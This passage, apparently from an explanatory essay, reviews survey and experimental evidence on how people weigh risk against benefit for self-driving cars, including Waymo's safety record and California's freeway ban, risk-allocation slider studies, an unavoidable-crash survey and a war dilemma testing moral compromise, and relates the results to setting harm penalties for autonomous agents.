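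The strictest answers are hard to explain by weighing alone. About 38 per cent of participants did not find even one death per 10 million people easy to accept from self-driving cars. With 20 hours a year at stake, a person who refused that risk after weighing it against the time would have to be willing to give up more than 200 hours to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. Some participants may have a cap of zero on the risk they accept. Others may have thought of the whole country, where one death per 10 million people means about 140 deaths a year. Liu, Wang and Vincent also warn that people struggle with very small numbers.

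### Drivers who think they are better than average

In the first survey in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), 1,745 Americans imagined taking a ride through Uber or Lyft. Half imagined riding in a self-driving car, and the rest imagined riding with a human driver whose safety record the company published. They used a slider to set the lowest level of safety they would accept, from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100 (no accidents). Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that had 10 per cent fewer accidents than the average driver.

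The survey's acceptance curve is a cumulative count of the minimum safety level each person would accept, so it shows directly how much people's stated limits differ. But the slider made everyone state a limit, including people who weigh risk against convenience. These people also have a minimum for any particular ride, but they would lower it if the ride were cheaper or faster, and the question specified neither price nor travel time. The top of the scale mixes people who would accept no accidents with people who would never ride in a self-driving car, because the slider gave the second group no other way to answer.

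A second survey, of 896 people, measured safety by rank among American drivers. Nineteen said they would ride in a self-driving car that ranked at the very bottom, but only one would ride with a human driver that bad. Shariff and colleagues suspect that the nineteen were enthusiasts. If so, they accepted the extra danger for the sake of the experience, which is consistent with people weighing one against the other.

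The researchers also asked people in the first survey what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 per cent. People who gave a higher figure than the share of accidents a self-driving car would avoid were much less likely to accept that car. For a car that avoided half of all accidents, their odds of accepting were less than a quarter of other people's.

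This could be a sensible comparison based on a false belief. A driver who expects to have a third as many accidents as average would expect to be less safe in a car that has half as many. Such a driver may demand a very safe car because of how they estimate their own safety, without having an unusually high λ.

A third study casts doubt on this explanation. Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 online participants that people tend to overrate themselves, for example as drivers. On average, those participants placed themselves at about the 61st percentile of drivers, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but the researchers detected no clear fall in what they demanded from self-driving cars. So people's opinion of their own driving may have little effect on how safe they want self-driving cars to be. People who give a high answer on one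 slider may simply do the same on the next.

On average, people in this study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent. The 79 per cent is a rank among drivers, while the Tianjin figure of four to five times as safe means preventing 75 to 80 per cent of deaths. The percentages are similar but not equivalent, because a driver who is safer than 79 per cent of others may avoid far fewer than 79 per cent of accidents.

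Making any of these figures a legal minimum could lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that allowing the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years. Their own results give reason to doubt that all those lives would be saved, because the cars would replace few human drivers if people refused to ride in them.

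### Waymo's passengers

People in several American cities can already choose whether to ride in a driverless car. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026.

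An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million Waymo miles, found a similar reduction of 81 per cent. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

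Waymo is already more than "four to five times as safe" when measured by injuries, so its passengers may not have lowered a demand of that size. But the Tianjin figure is about deaths, and we can't yet say whether Waymo does as well on those. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate that a reliable comparison would take billions of miles.

The number of rides doesn't show how passengers trade benefit against risk either. Someone who books a Waymo prefers it to the other ways of making that trip. They may think the benefit outweighs the risk, or the risk may be below a fixed limit on what they will accept. The count leaves out people who refuse to ride and includes frequent passengers many times, so half a million rides a week could come from a small share of the public who are the most willing to accept self-driving cars.

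### California's freeway bar

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from those freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes the two events the DMV cited. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. In response, Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets but continued its service on city streets. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported on 30 November that the cars were still off the freeways.

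Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101, and its average record was excellent, so the California DMV's freeway ban looks like a limit on a kind of conduct. The conditions for lifting the ban support that interpretation. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Avoiding more crashes in the city wouldn't restore its freeway access, as it could if the DMV used a single weighted total of harm.

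But a regulator who weighed everything might also have barred the cars from freeways. They can still drive on city streets and go on preventing injuries there. The bar gives up quicker trips and any safety benefit on freeways, which the published averages don't measure; Waymo has described its human benchmarks as rates for surface streets. The DMV had to weigh those benefits against the risk to construction workers on foot near fast traffic. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* counts 11 entries into closed lanes since 1 October. Waymo reported no collisions in those events, but 11 entries are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each entry had an almost one-in-four chance of a collision, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of no collisions in all 11.

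The DMV also didn't require zero errors. Waymo recorded 13 entries into freeway construction zones in Arizona and California in April and May, then chose to pause its freeway rides. It began to resume them in late June with new software, and the DMV imposed the full bar only after the entries continued. Traffic law sets clearer limits on conduct. For example, a driver who passes a school bus with its red lights flashing breaks the law even if no child is hurt. Federal investigators are examining nearly 3,000 Waymo cars over this conduct, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

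A designer who wants an agent to respect such limits has to count violations separately, because if $H$ measures only expected injuries, driving through an empty construction zone adds almost nothing to it. Waymo's account of the earlier entries, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), suggests that something similar can happen in practice. It attributes them to cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Part of the remedy was to give construction zones more priority over the other hazards, but the filing doesn't specify whether this meant a larger weight or a strict order. A strict order could also be dangerous, since a car that never crossed a line of cones might stay in the path of a skidding lorry. Neither a weight nor a cap helps when the car fails to recognise the zone.

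The DMV's decision also doesn't measure what riders want, because officials have to protect road workers, who gain nothing from a passenger's faster trip, and would have to answer for a death that followed repeated warnings. Passengers may see it differently. Clubic reports that they used to complain about longer routes when Waymo avoided freeways, but one passenger told CBS News he thought he and his fiancée were going to die when their Waymo sped through a construction zone in May. To find out how riders trade time against risk, researchers would have to offer them freeway trips that differ in minutes saved and in how often such incidents happen, and put the same choices to road workers.

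## Where people would place a self-driving car between other road users

A self-driving car shifts risk between people even when it obeys every traffic rule. If it keeps further from the cyclist on its right, it drives closer to the van on its left. People who disagree about how safe such a car must be overall may still agree on how it should divide the remaining risk. Researchers have tested this for everyday traffic and for unavoidable crashes.

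People in these experiments trade one harm against another, and no choice saves time or gets more done, so the results can't be used to estimate λ in minutes. Someone who will weigh deaths against deaths may still refuse to weigh them against time. The results do show something about the form of people's preferences about harm, including a form between a weight and a cap.

### A car with 99 positions

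Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could move the car left or right through 99 positions. They read that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that the risk of hitting either road user grew as the car got closer to them. Red bars under the two road users showed these risks.

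Each participant saw one of 29 versions of the picture. The versions differed in how many people sat in the neighbouring cars, whether a car or a cyclist was on the right, and whether the participant was riding in the yellow car. Krügel and Uhl also mirrored the versions with two neighbouring cars, so that the fuller car was on the left in some and on the right in others.

The middle position gave the lowest total risk of a collision. Moving away from it raised that total but could make the likeliest collision a less deadly one. Suppose the yellow car is empty, with five people in the car on one side and one person in the car on the other. Suppose also that the risk of hitting a neighbour is one in a million from the middle, doubles with every 10 steps towards that neighbour and halves with every 10 steps away. (These figures are invented, but the risk in the experiment also grew exponentially.)

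| Steps towards the car with one person | Hits the car with five (per million) | Hits the car with one (per million) | Any collision (per million) | Expected deaths (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 | 5.25 |
| 30 | 0.125 | 8 | 8.125 | 8.625 |

A move of ten steps causes 25 per cent more collisions but 25 per cent fewer deaths. Someone who wants the fewest deaths would stop after about 12 steps. A move of 30 steps causes more collisions and more deaths than no move at all.

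On average, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle when each neighbouring car held one person, and closer to the car with fewer people when the numbers differed. When the self-driving car was empty, each one-unit rise in the ratio of passengers, such as from 2:1 to 3:1, moved it about 2.2 steps further from the fuller car. A change from 1:1 to 5:1 therefore moved it about 9 steps.

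Something unrelated to the victims also affected where people placed the car. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in a preprint of *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, report that people moved an empty car about 4 steps less when the fuller car was on the right. In three of those versions, the average position was not clearly different from the middle. The researchers suggest this may be because German drivers are used to leaving a gap for emergency vehicles beside the far left lane. That habit would affect both mirrored versions in the same way, so it can't explain why the average position changed in every pair when the fuller car switched sides.

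Cyclists got slightly more room than a lone car passenger on the other side, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). When the car on the left filled up, participants moved the yellow car towards the cyclist too. In the preprint, the cyclist got clearly more room than a lone driver in the same place once the other car held four or five people. Every collision was fatal, so this can't be because cyclists are easier to injure. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people may favour cyclists because they put others at less risk. However, their later study in eight countries found no such preference in any of them beyond what cyclists' greater vulnerability would explain.

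### Avoiding collisions first

Krügel (2024) explains, in a dissertation also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, that engineers often give avoiding collisions the highest priority. Applied strictly, this means minimising the chance of any collision and considering the number of victims only when options tie on that chance. Only the middle position on the slider has the lowest total risk, so a person with this priority would put the car there whoever was in the other cars.

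The average placements show that this rule doesn't describe the whole group, but they don't show that people gave the number of victims much weight. Near the middle, a small step toward the one person shifts risk away from the five and hardly changes the total risk of a collision, because the rise on one side nearly cancels the fall on the other. In the invented example, 5 steps raise the number of collisions by 6 per cent and cut deaths by 17 per cent. Anyone who cares at all about the number of victims should therefore move the car a little. Someone who puts avoiding collisions first but accepts a few per cent more than the minimum should do the same.

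The averages also do not show that each person applies a smooth weight. If 56 people in 100 put avoiding collisions strictly first and left the car in the middle, while the other 44 moved it 20 steps towards the emptier car, the average shift would be 8.8 steps. That is almost exactly what the experiment found at five to one, yet most of this group would be following the engineers' rule. Different limits among the 44 could also make the average rise steadily with the number of passengers, as different caps did with the rug.

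Individual placements varied widely. The regression fit for empty cars implies a standard deviation of about 19 steps around the average line, twice the shift at five to one. Placing the car at random would give about 29. Some of this variation is error in using the slider. When Krügel and Uhl asked 51 people in a follow-up where the risk of a collision was lowest, the average answer was the middle, but the standard deviation was still about 12 steps. The rest probably reflects real disagreement, but with one placement per person, it is impossible to tell which rule anyone was following.

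Earlier American experiments by the same researchers, which Krügel summarises, provide better evidence that many individuals reject the strict order. In one, an empty self-driving car had to endanger either five road workers or a single worker. The risk of hitting the single worker was always 1 per cent. When the risk of hitting the five was also 1 per cent, 90 per cent of participants chose to endanger the single worker. That share fell gradually as the risk to the five dropped to 0.2 per cent. The answers closely matched those in a trolley version, where 49 per cent chose to endanger the single person even when the group's risk was a fifth of that person's.

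A person who puts avoiding collisions first would never make that choice, so barring mistakes, about half the participants were following some other rule. People who count expected deaths should also split evenly, because five people at a fifth of the risk makes the two options equal. But people who count only expected deaths would all have endangered the single worker at 0.5 per cent, where the expected deaths are 2.5 to 1, and the share who did so had already fallen by then. Some people seem to mind the collision itself as well as the deaths.

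*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to eight countries and almost 11,000 participants. Preferences were very similar across cultures. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment about unavoidable crashes, groups of countries differed more, for example in how strongly they favoured the young over the old. In all eight countries, the vast majority of participants did not place the car where an accident was least likely, which Krügel and Uhl interpret as weighing probability against severity.

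That claim is about individuals, so the German averages can't support it. Its strength also depends on what counts as a departure. If slider errors follow a bell curve with the same spread as in the German follow-up, about two-thirds of people who aim for the middle will miss it by more than 5 steps. A count of people who missed the exact middle would therefore include many who were aiming for it. A better test would compare the spread of placements with the spread when people are asked only to find the safest position.

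### Risk to oneself

Participants who imagined riding in the yellow car had a selfish reason to keep it in the middle, because they would die in a collision with either neighbour. On average they still moved it away from the fuller car, by about 1.6 steps per unit of the passenger ratio, compared with 2.2 when the yellow car was empty. The difference of about 0.6 is smaller than its standard error of 0.8.

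Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain this. In the follow-up, 50 of the 57 people who compared pictures of the car in the middle and close to the emptier neighbour correctly said that a collision was less likely in the middle. On a final question without pictures, 99 of all 108 participants answered correctly. But they came from the main study, which had excluded anyone who failed either of two questions about the rules. Of the 4,104 people counted in the preprint, only 1,807 passed both. The results therefore describe people who could follow a fairly abstract explanation of risk, who may differ from everyone else.

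Krügel and Uhl were surprised because earlier surveys had found a "social dilemma". In those surveys, people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but didn't want to buy one. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic when they face a small risk than when they face certain death.

However, a fixed preference could produce both results. Suppose someone counts their own death as heavily as the deaths of five strangers. They wouldn't want a car that would kill them to save three pedestrians, but they would accept a slightly higher risk of their own death if it greatly reduced the risk to five people in another car.

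We can check whether the German data leave room for such a person. Suppose each step changes the risks by a constant factor, as in the invented example. The position with the fewest expected deaths then depends on the logarithm of the ratio of losses on the two sides. For an empty car at five to one, the measured shift was 8.7 steps. With the participant aboard, a collision kills six people on one side and two on the other, so someone who counts every life equally should move

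$$8.7 \times \frac{\ln(6/2)}{\ln(5/1)} \approx 5.9 \text{ steps.}$$

Someone who counts their own life as five compares 10 with 6 and should move 2.8 steps. The measured shift was 6.5 steps, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.4 to 10.6, which is consistent with both preferences. The experiment is good evidence that strict priority for oneself does not describe the whole group, but it could easily have missed a strong bias towards oneself. Participants also risked nothing by being generous. Krügel and Uhl propose a version in which people lose money if "their" car has a collision.

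The eight-country study found no social dilemma in everyday traffic either. Some engineers are already building cars that accept a little extra risk to benefit others. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that can minimise risk from the viewpoint of any road user. Overall risk was lowest when the planner balanced everyone's risk, which left its own car slightly worse off. Krügel and Uhl discuss patents from Google and Waymo that describe multiplying the probability of each bad event by its size and adding up the results, but don't specify who decides the sizes.

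### A charge for the first victim

If people mind a collision for its own sake, how bad they find it should depend on more than the number of victims. An experiment on unavoidable crashes suggests how the collision itself and the number of victims might combine. *Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2017 survey of 1,317 people in Sweden. In the scenario, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car that can't stop in time. If the car drives on, it hits the rock and its passengers die. If it swerves, it kills the pedestrians on a crossing. Each participant made up to 10 choices as an impartial observer, with one to five people in each group.

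Habla and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three versions. In the control version, everyone was an adult and nobody was to blame. In another, the pedestrians were crossing against a red light, and in the third they were 10-year-old children.

They fitted a logit model in which the weights could vary from person to person. For an average person in the control version, the value of driving on when there are $P$ passengers is $6.21 - 1.87P$, and the value of swerving when there are $Q$ pedestrians is $-1.97Q$. The 6.21 is a preference for driving on that doesn't depend on how many people are at risk. The two options are equally good when

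$$P = \frac{6.21 + 1.97Q}{1.87} \approx 3.33 + 1.05Q.$$

Each additional pedestrian therefore counts about the same as one passenger, but swerving itself adds a fixed penalty equal to more than three passengers' lives. Sacrificing one pedestrian is acceptable only if it saves at least 4.38 passengers, which in practice means five.

| Version | Fixed charge (passengers) | Charge per pedestrian (passengers) | Passengers that offset the first pedestrian |
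|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.33 | 1.05 | 4.38 |
| Pedestrians crossing on red | 1.50 | 0.86 | 2.36 |
| Children | 4.49 | 1.45 | 5.94 |

The next table compares the control version, whose fixed penalty works like the one for a taboo trade, with a plain weight and a cap of zero.

| Pedestrians killed | Passengers required, weight of 1.05 only | Passengers required, fixed charge plus weight | Passengers required, cap of zero |
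|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.4 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 2.1 | 5.4 | No number is enough |
| 5 | 5.3 | 8.6 | No number is enough |

For a person who applies a fixed penalty, the number of passengers who must be saved for each pedestrian killed falls from 4.4 when one pedestrian dies to 1.7 when five do. This person would refuse to kill one pedestrian to save four passengers but would do it to save five, so an observer who saw only the refusal might wrongly conclude that they would never sacrifice a pedestrian.

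The same form can apply to the robot and the rug. Suppose an owner minds any dirt on the rug as much as a 15-minute delay, and each dirty tile as much as another 2 minutes. Route A then counts as 37 minutes, B as 33 and C as 30, so the owner chooses C, which goes round the rug. Without the fixed charge of 15 minutes, the owner would choose B. If C took 40 minutes instead of 30, the owner with the fixed charge would also choose B, but an owner with a cap of zero, who accepts no dirt at all, would still choose C. The fixed charge doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because both routes dirty the rug. A study can therefore detect a fixed charge only if it offers an option that avoids that kind of harm.

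In every scenario in the Swedish survey, driving on killed at least one passenger and swerving killed at least one pedestrian. If people attach a fixed penalty to killing any passengers as well as to killing any pedestrians, the 3.33 is only the difference between the two. It might also reflect a dislike of swerving itself. Habla and colleagues call it "swerve aversion" and suggest, among other causes, that people may blame the passengers for bringing a car onto the road or may not want an algorithm to kill by taking action.

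The charge fell by more than half when the pedestrians had crossed on red, although the car made the same turn, so dislike of the manoeuvre can't be the whole explanation. An earlier experiment that Habla and colleagues cite also found that changing the default path didn't change people's decisions. Blame and concern for bystanders therefore probably account for much of the charge. To measure a charge for causing any harm at all, researchers could add cases in which the car can swerve into an empty field but doing so has some other drawback.

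The figure of six passengers per child is also an extrapolation, since nobody was asked about more than five. The higher weight on each additional child depends on the model. When Habla and colleagues used a model that gave everyone the same weights, each additional child counted as about 1.06 passengers instead of 1.45. The total for the control version hardly changed, at 4.3.

### Does anyone have a fixed charge?

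In the control version, 53 per cent of participants always spared the pedestrians, 24 per cent always saved the larger group when the numbers differed, and 8 per cent always saved the passengers. So up to 85 per cent always followed a simple rule, and none of the three rules is a fixed penalty plus a weight.

A mixture of people who always spare the pedestrians and people who count heads would also produce the average result. The first group raises the estimated preference for driving on, regardless of the numbers. The second responds to the numbers and counts a passenger and a pedestrian equally. The average then shows a large fixed penalty for swerving and equal weights for passengers and pedestrians, even if no individual has both. The model lets the penalty vary between people, and its standard deviation is about 4.5 passengers, which is more than the average penalty. The model also implies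 that 23 per cent of people would prefer the car to swerve if they ignored the numbers.

Many people who always spared the pedestrians may have had a fixed penalty for sacrificing them that the survey was too narrow to reveal. Someone with exactly the average weights who never made a mistake would need to save 5.4 passengers to sacrifice two pedestrians, and the car never held more than five. This person would swerve in only one of the 25 possible combinations of passengers and pedestrians, the one with five passengers and one pedestrian. Each participant saw at most 10 combinations, so anyone with these weights who didn't see that one would seem to give pedestrians strict priority.

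The answers to that combination suggest that numbers mattered to some people. When the passengers outnumbered the pedestrians by one, 35 per cent of choices in the control version were to swerve. The share rose to 40, 46 and 52 per cent as the majority grew to two, three and four. It would have stayed level if everyone had followed one of the three simple rules. The 35 per cent who swerved for a majority of one must have had a charge far below the average of 3.33. Testing 10 or 50 passengers against one pedestrian would show how many of the others would swerve if the majority were large enough.

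The slider could also help measure a fixed charge, because it can vary the chance of a collision separately from the number of deaths. If a person counts one unit for each death plus a charge $F$ for any collision, the losses at five to one are $F+5$ and $F+1$. The person in the invented example moves an empty car 12 steps with no fixed charge and about 5 steps with $F = 3.33$. As $F$ grows, they end up in the middle, like someone who puts avoiding collisions first. Krügel and Uhl know the formula behind their red bars, so they could estimate an average $F$ from the existing placements, but estimates for individuals would need several placements from each person.

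## A war dilemma that allowed compromise

The Swedish participants could only let the car drive on or make it swerve, so someone who would kill a pedestrian for a large enough gain often gave the same answers as someone who never would. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) gave people choices in between. The experiment involved no machine, and both sides of the trade were human lives. But it asked each person 21 versions of the same question, varying both the gain and the harm, which makes it one of the clearest tests of whether people weigh harm or simply forbid it.

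### Soldiers against civilians

Two foreign countries, A and B, have been at war for years. A is certain to win and has to decide how. If it fights only the opposing army, many soldiers will die, about half from each side, but almost no civilians. If it bombs B's cities, civilians will die, but B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. A can also combine the two. Participants chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right to them.

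In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die unless A bombs, and saving them all means killing 4 million civilians. The bombing therefore saves about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills.

| Civilians killed (millions) | Soldiers killed (millions) | Total deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

Across the 21 scenarios, the number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million and the number of civilians from 1 to 6 million. Each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, so killing all the civilians always led to the fewest deaths. Fifteen scenarios had at least one intermediate option. The other six offered only the two extremes, like a standard trolley problem.

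Each participant answered all 21 questions twice. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, the civilians had supported the war (for 845 participants) or the soldiers had volunteered (for the other 900). The 1,745 participants were American adults recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2016.

### Who compromised

| Pattern over 21 answers | Both unwilling | Civilians supported the war | Soldiers volunteered |
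|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised at least once | 64% | 57% | 47% |
| Switched between the extremes | 6% | 5% | 8% |
| Always minimised deaths | 17% | 29% | 10% |
| Always spared civilians | 14% | 9% | 36% |

Across both rounds, 71 per cent of people compromised at least once. Few can have done so by accident, because 85 per cent of the people who compromised in a round did so at least three times. On average, they chose an intermediate option in about 9 of the 15 scenarios that had one.

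A constant exchange rate between civilian and soldier deaths can't explain these compromises. Suppose someone counts one civilian as two soldiers. If each civilian killed saves three soldiers, killing the last million civilians is as worthwhile as killing the first million, so this person would kill them all. If each saves only 1.5, the person would kill none. Guzmán and colleagues show in their supplementary material that a constant exchange rate always leads to one of these extremes, except in exact ties. Adding a fixed penalty for killing any civilians, like the one that fitted the Swedish averages, doesn't help, because the penalty is the same however many are killed and so gives no reason to stop halfway.

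When both the soldiers and the civilians were unwilling, 14 per cent of people always spared the civilians, so at most 14 per cent were following an absolute ban on killing them. Some of these people may hold a protected value, one they say must not be traded for any amount of another good, but someone who values one civilian as much as eight soldiers would have given the same answers. When the soldiers had volunteered, 36 per cent always spared the civilians. The researchers assigned people to the different versions at random, so most of that 36 per cent would probably have sacrificed some civilians to save conscripts, which an absolute ban would not allow.

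### Does a larger gain change the answer?

The share of soldiers that people chose to save rose, on average, with the number saved per civilian killed. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages in which the value of an outcome is

$$v = \alpha^{1/\sigma} c^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} s^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}.$$

Here $c$ is the number of civilians spared, $s$ is the number of soldiers saved, $\alpha$ is the weight on civilians, and $\sigma$ measures how strongly choices respond to the number of soldiers saved per civilian. When both groups were unwilling, $\alpha$ was 0.61 and $\sigma$ was 1.99. The exchange rate, in soldiers per civilian, is then

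$$\left(\frac{\alpha s}{(1-\alpha)c}\right)^{1/\sigma}.$$

In the scenario with 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians, the curve implies that after 1 million civilian deaths, people require 0.9 soldiers to be saved for each additional civilian killed. This rate rises to 1.5 after 2 million deaths and 2.7 after 3 million. Bombing saves 1.5 soldiers per civilian killed, so the curve predicts that people would stop the bombing about halfway, at around 2 million civilian deaths. A designer who copied this pattern would need a λ that rises as the harm accumulates.

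Willingness also changes the rate. When equal numbers of civilians and soldiers survive, one civilian counts as about 1.25 soldiers if both groups are unwilling, 1.0 if the civilians supported the war, and 2.1 if the soldiers volunteered. The Swedish participants similarly gave less protection to pedestrians who had crossed on red. An agent that uses one λ for all its victims would ignore whether they had accepted a risk.

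The curve shows averages that include the people who always chose an extreme, so it doesn't describe any particular person. It also doesn't rule out that people cap the number of civilians they would kill. Someone who would kill at most 1 million civilians chooses the second row of the first table, which counts as a compromise, and also seems to respond to the gain. With 7 million soldiers at risk, this cap allows A to save only 1 million of them if saving them all would kill 6 million civilians, but all 7 million if it would kill 1 million.

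The six scenarios without an intermediate option make it much easier to tell whether people cap civilian deaths or weigh them against the soldiers saved. In each, either 1 million civilians die or none do, while the number of soldiers saved varies from 2 to 7 million. A person with a fixed cap on civilian deaths would give the same answer all six times. The share who chose to bomb rose with the number of soldiers saved, so at least some people were weighing the gain against the harm.

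The number of soldiers at risk provides another check on whether people capped civilian deaths. When each civilian killed saves two soldiers, a cap of 1 million civilian deaths saves all the soldiers if 2 million are at risk, half if 4 million are, and a third if 6 million are. In the experiment, the average share saved was about the same whatever the number at risk, though a minority could still have had caps. The data are public, and counting the people who changed their answer within the six two-option scenarios would give a rough minimum for how many were weighing soldiers' lives against civilians'.

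### Consistency over 21 choices

Guzmán and colleagues also tested whether each person's answers were consistent, using the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference from economics. By choosing an outcome, a person reveals that they consider it at least as good as the others on offer. If their choices reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that they consider one outcome at least as good as another, the axiom requires that no other choice reveal that they consider the second better. The test also assumes that people prefer an outcome with more survivors of one kind and no fewer of the other.

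Two choices are enough to violate the axiom. Suppose that in the scenario with 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians, someone saves all the soldiers and no civilians rather than saving 4 million soldiers and sparing 1 million civilians. In the scenario with 7 million soldiers and 2 million civilians, they save 3 million soldiers and spare 1 million civilians rather than saving all 7 million soldiers. They have given up 1 million civilians to save 2 million more soldiers, but refused to give up the same number of civilians to save 4 million more soldiers.

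The first choice reveals that 6 million soldiers are at least as good as 4 million soldiers and 1 million civilians, which is better than 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians. The second choice reveals that 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians are at least as good as 7 million soldiers, which is better than 6 million. Together, the choices imply the contradiction that 6 million soldiers are better than 6 million soldiers.

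One careless answer can produce many violations, because it conflicts with every comparison in the chain. In an example with three scenarios, Guzmán and colleagues count 15 violations from a single cycle. Over all 21 scenarios, a person can make up to 152. These are the results when both groups were unwilling:

| Group | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
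| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated random answers | About 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated answers drawn from different participants | About 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated consistent people who slip once | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The simulated people in the fourth row respond to the gain as the participants did on average, but each of their answers comes from a different person, so the answers need not be consistent with one another. Real participants did far better on consistency, and better even than consistent people who slip once. In the other two versions of the war dilemma, 77 to 78 per cent of participants made no violations.

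The 71 per cent includes people who always chose the same extreme, which satisfies the axiom automatically. About 31 per cent of participants did this when both groups were unwilling. Their answers would be consistent whether they weighed lives, obeyed a ban or clicked on the first option every time. The 59 per cent among people who compromised is therefore more informative.

Even consistent compromise can come from following a fixed rule, without weighing. In the 21 scenarios used by Guzmán and colleagues, a cap of 1 million civilian deaths produces 15 compromises and no violations. So does always taking the middle option, provided the person takes the one with fewer civilian deaths when two are equally central and answers the six two-option scenarios in the same way. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromise. The paper also concludes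 that conscious reasoning couldn't produce it, since a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons, but neither rule requires any record of past choices.

The consistency test is therefore good evidence that people weren't answering at random, but the case that they weighed task completion against harm depends on their compromises and their response to larger gains. The compromises show that most people weren't applying an absolute ban. People's answers also changed across the six two-option scenarios, which is evidence against both simple rules, since following either one would give the same answer in all six.

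### The exchange with Greene

Guzmán and colleagues designed the experiment to test the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. In this theory, people feel alarm at the thought of harming an innocent person, while a slower process of reasoning counts the lives saved. Cushman and Greene suggested in 2012 that such conflicts feel intractable because both processes produce absolute demands, and they called for a test. If one demand is to kill no civilians and the other is to minimize deaths, nobody should find a middle option right. Guzmán and colleagues concluded that the many compromises refute this idea. They proposed instead that the mind unconsciously assigns weights to the competing values, works out which outcomes are available and picks the best.

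Greene objected in a 2023 letter to the same journal that the dual-process theory leaves room for compromise. He drew on earlier work with Amitai Shenhav, in which people reach an overall judgment by combining an emotional aversion to harm with an assessment of the benefits. On this view, the aversion can count against the benefits without overriding them.

In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that Greene had missed their main point, that people compromised consistently. They argued that the earlier work tested only how acceptable people find extreme options, and that the theory is too vague to predict how many civilians a person would sacrifice. They added that the theory has no mechanism for finding the best available option, so no version of it can explain compromises that satisfy the axiom.

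The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the claim about every version of the theory seems too strong, because a person whose reasoning settled on a cap of 1 million deaths would compromise consistently without finding the best balance. Both sides accept that people can compromise between harming civilians and saving soldiers, which matters more than the dispute to someone setting a penalty. If the alarm acts as one weight among others, the two theories may predict much the same choices.

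### From bombing to side effects

Country A deliberately kills the civilians to make B surrender. Guzmán and colleagues chose this design because people find harm less acceptable as a means to an end than as a side effect. Fewer people may therefore absolutely refuse to accept accidental damage by an agent than refused the bombing. However, the bombing saves other people's lives, and someone who would sacrifice some civilians to save more soldiers might not sacrifice any to save time.

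Participants also judged a distant war in which they had no part, and they reported what felt right, which may differ from what they would do or let a machine do. The effect of willingness may be partly due to the instructions. Between the two rounds, participants saw a message saying that only the attitude of the civilians or the soldiers had changed, which may have prompted them to change their answers. This doubt applies less to their response to larger gains, because the 21 scenarios came in random order with no such message between them.

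### Cadets with a robot adviser

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, added an artificial agent to the dilemma, but only as an adviser. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a command simulation with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. The cadets then faced a single war dilemma with five options and the same total deaths as in the first table above.

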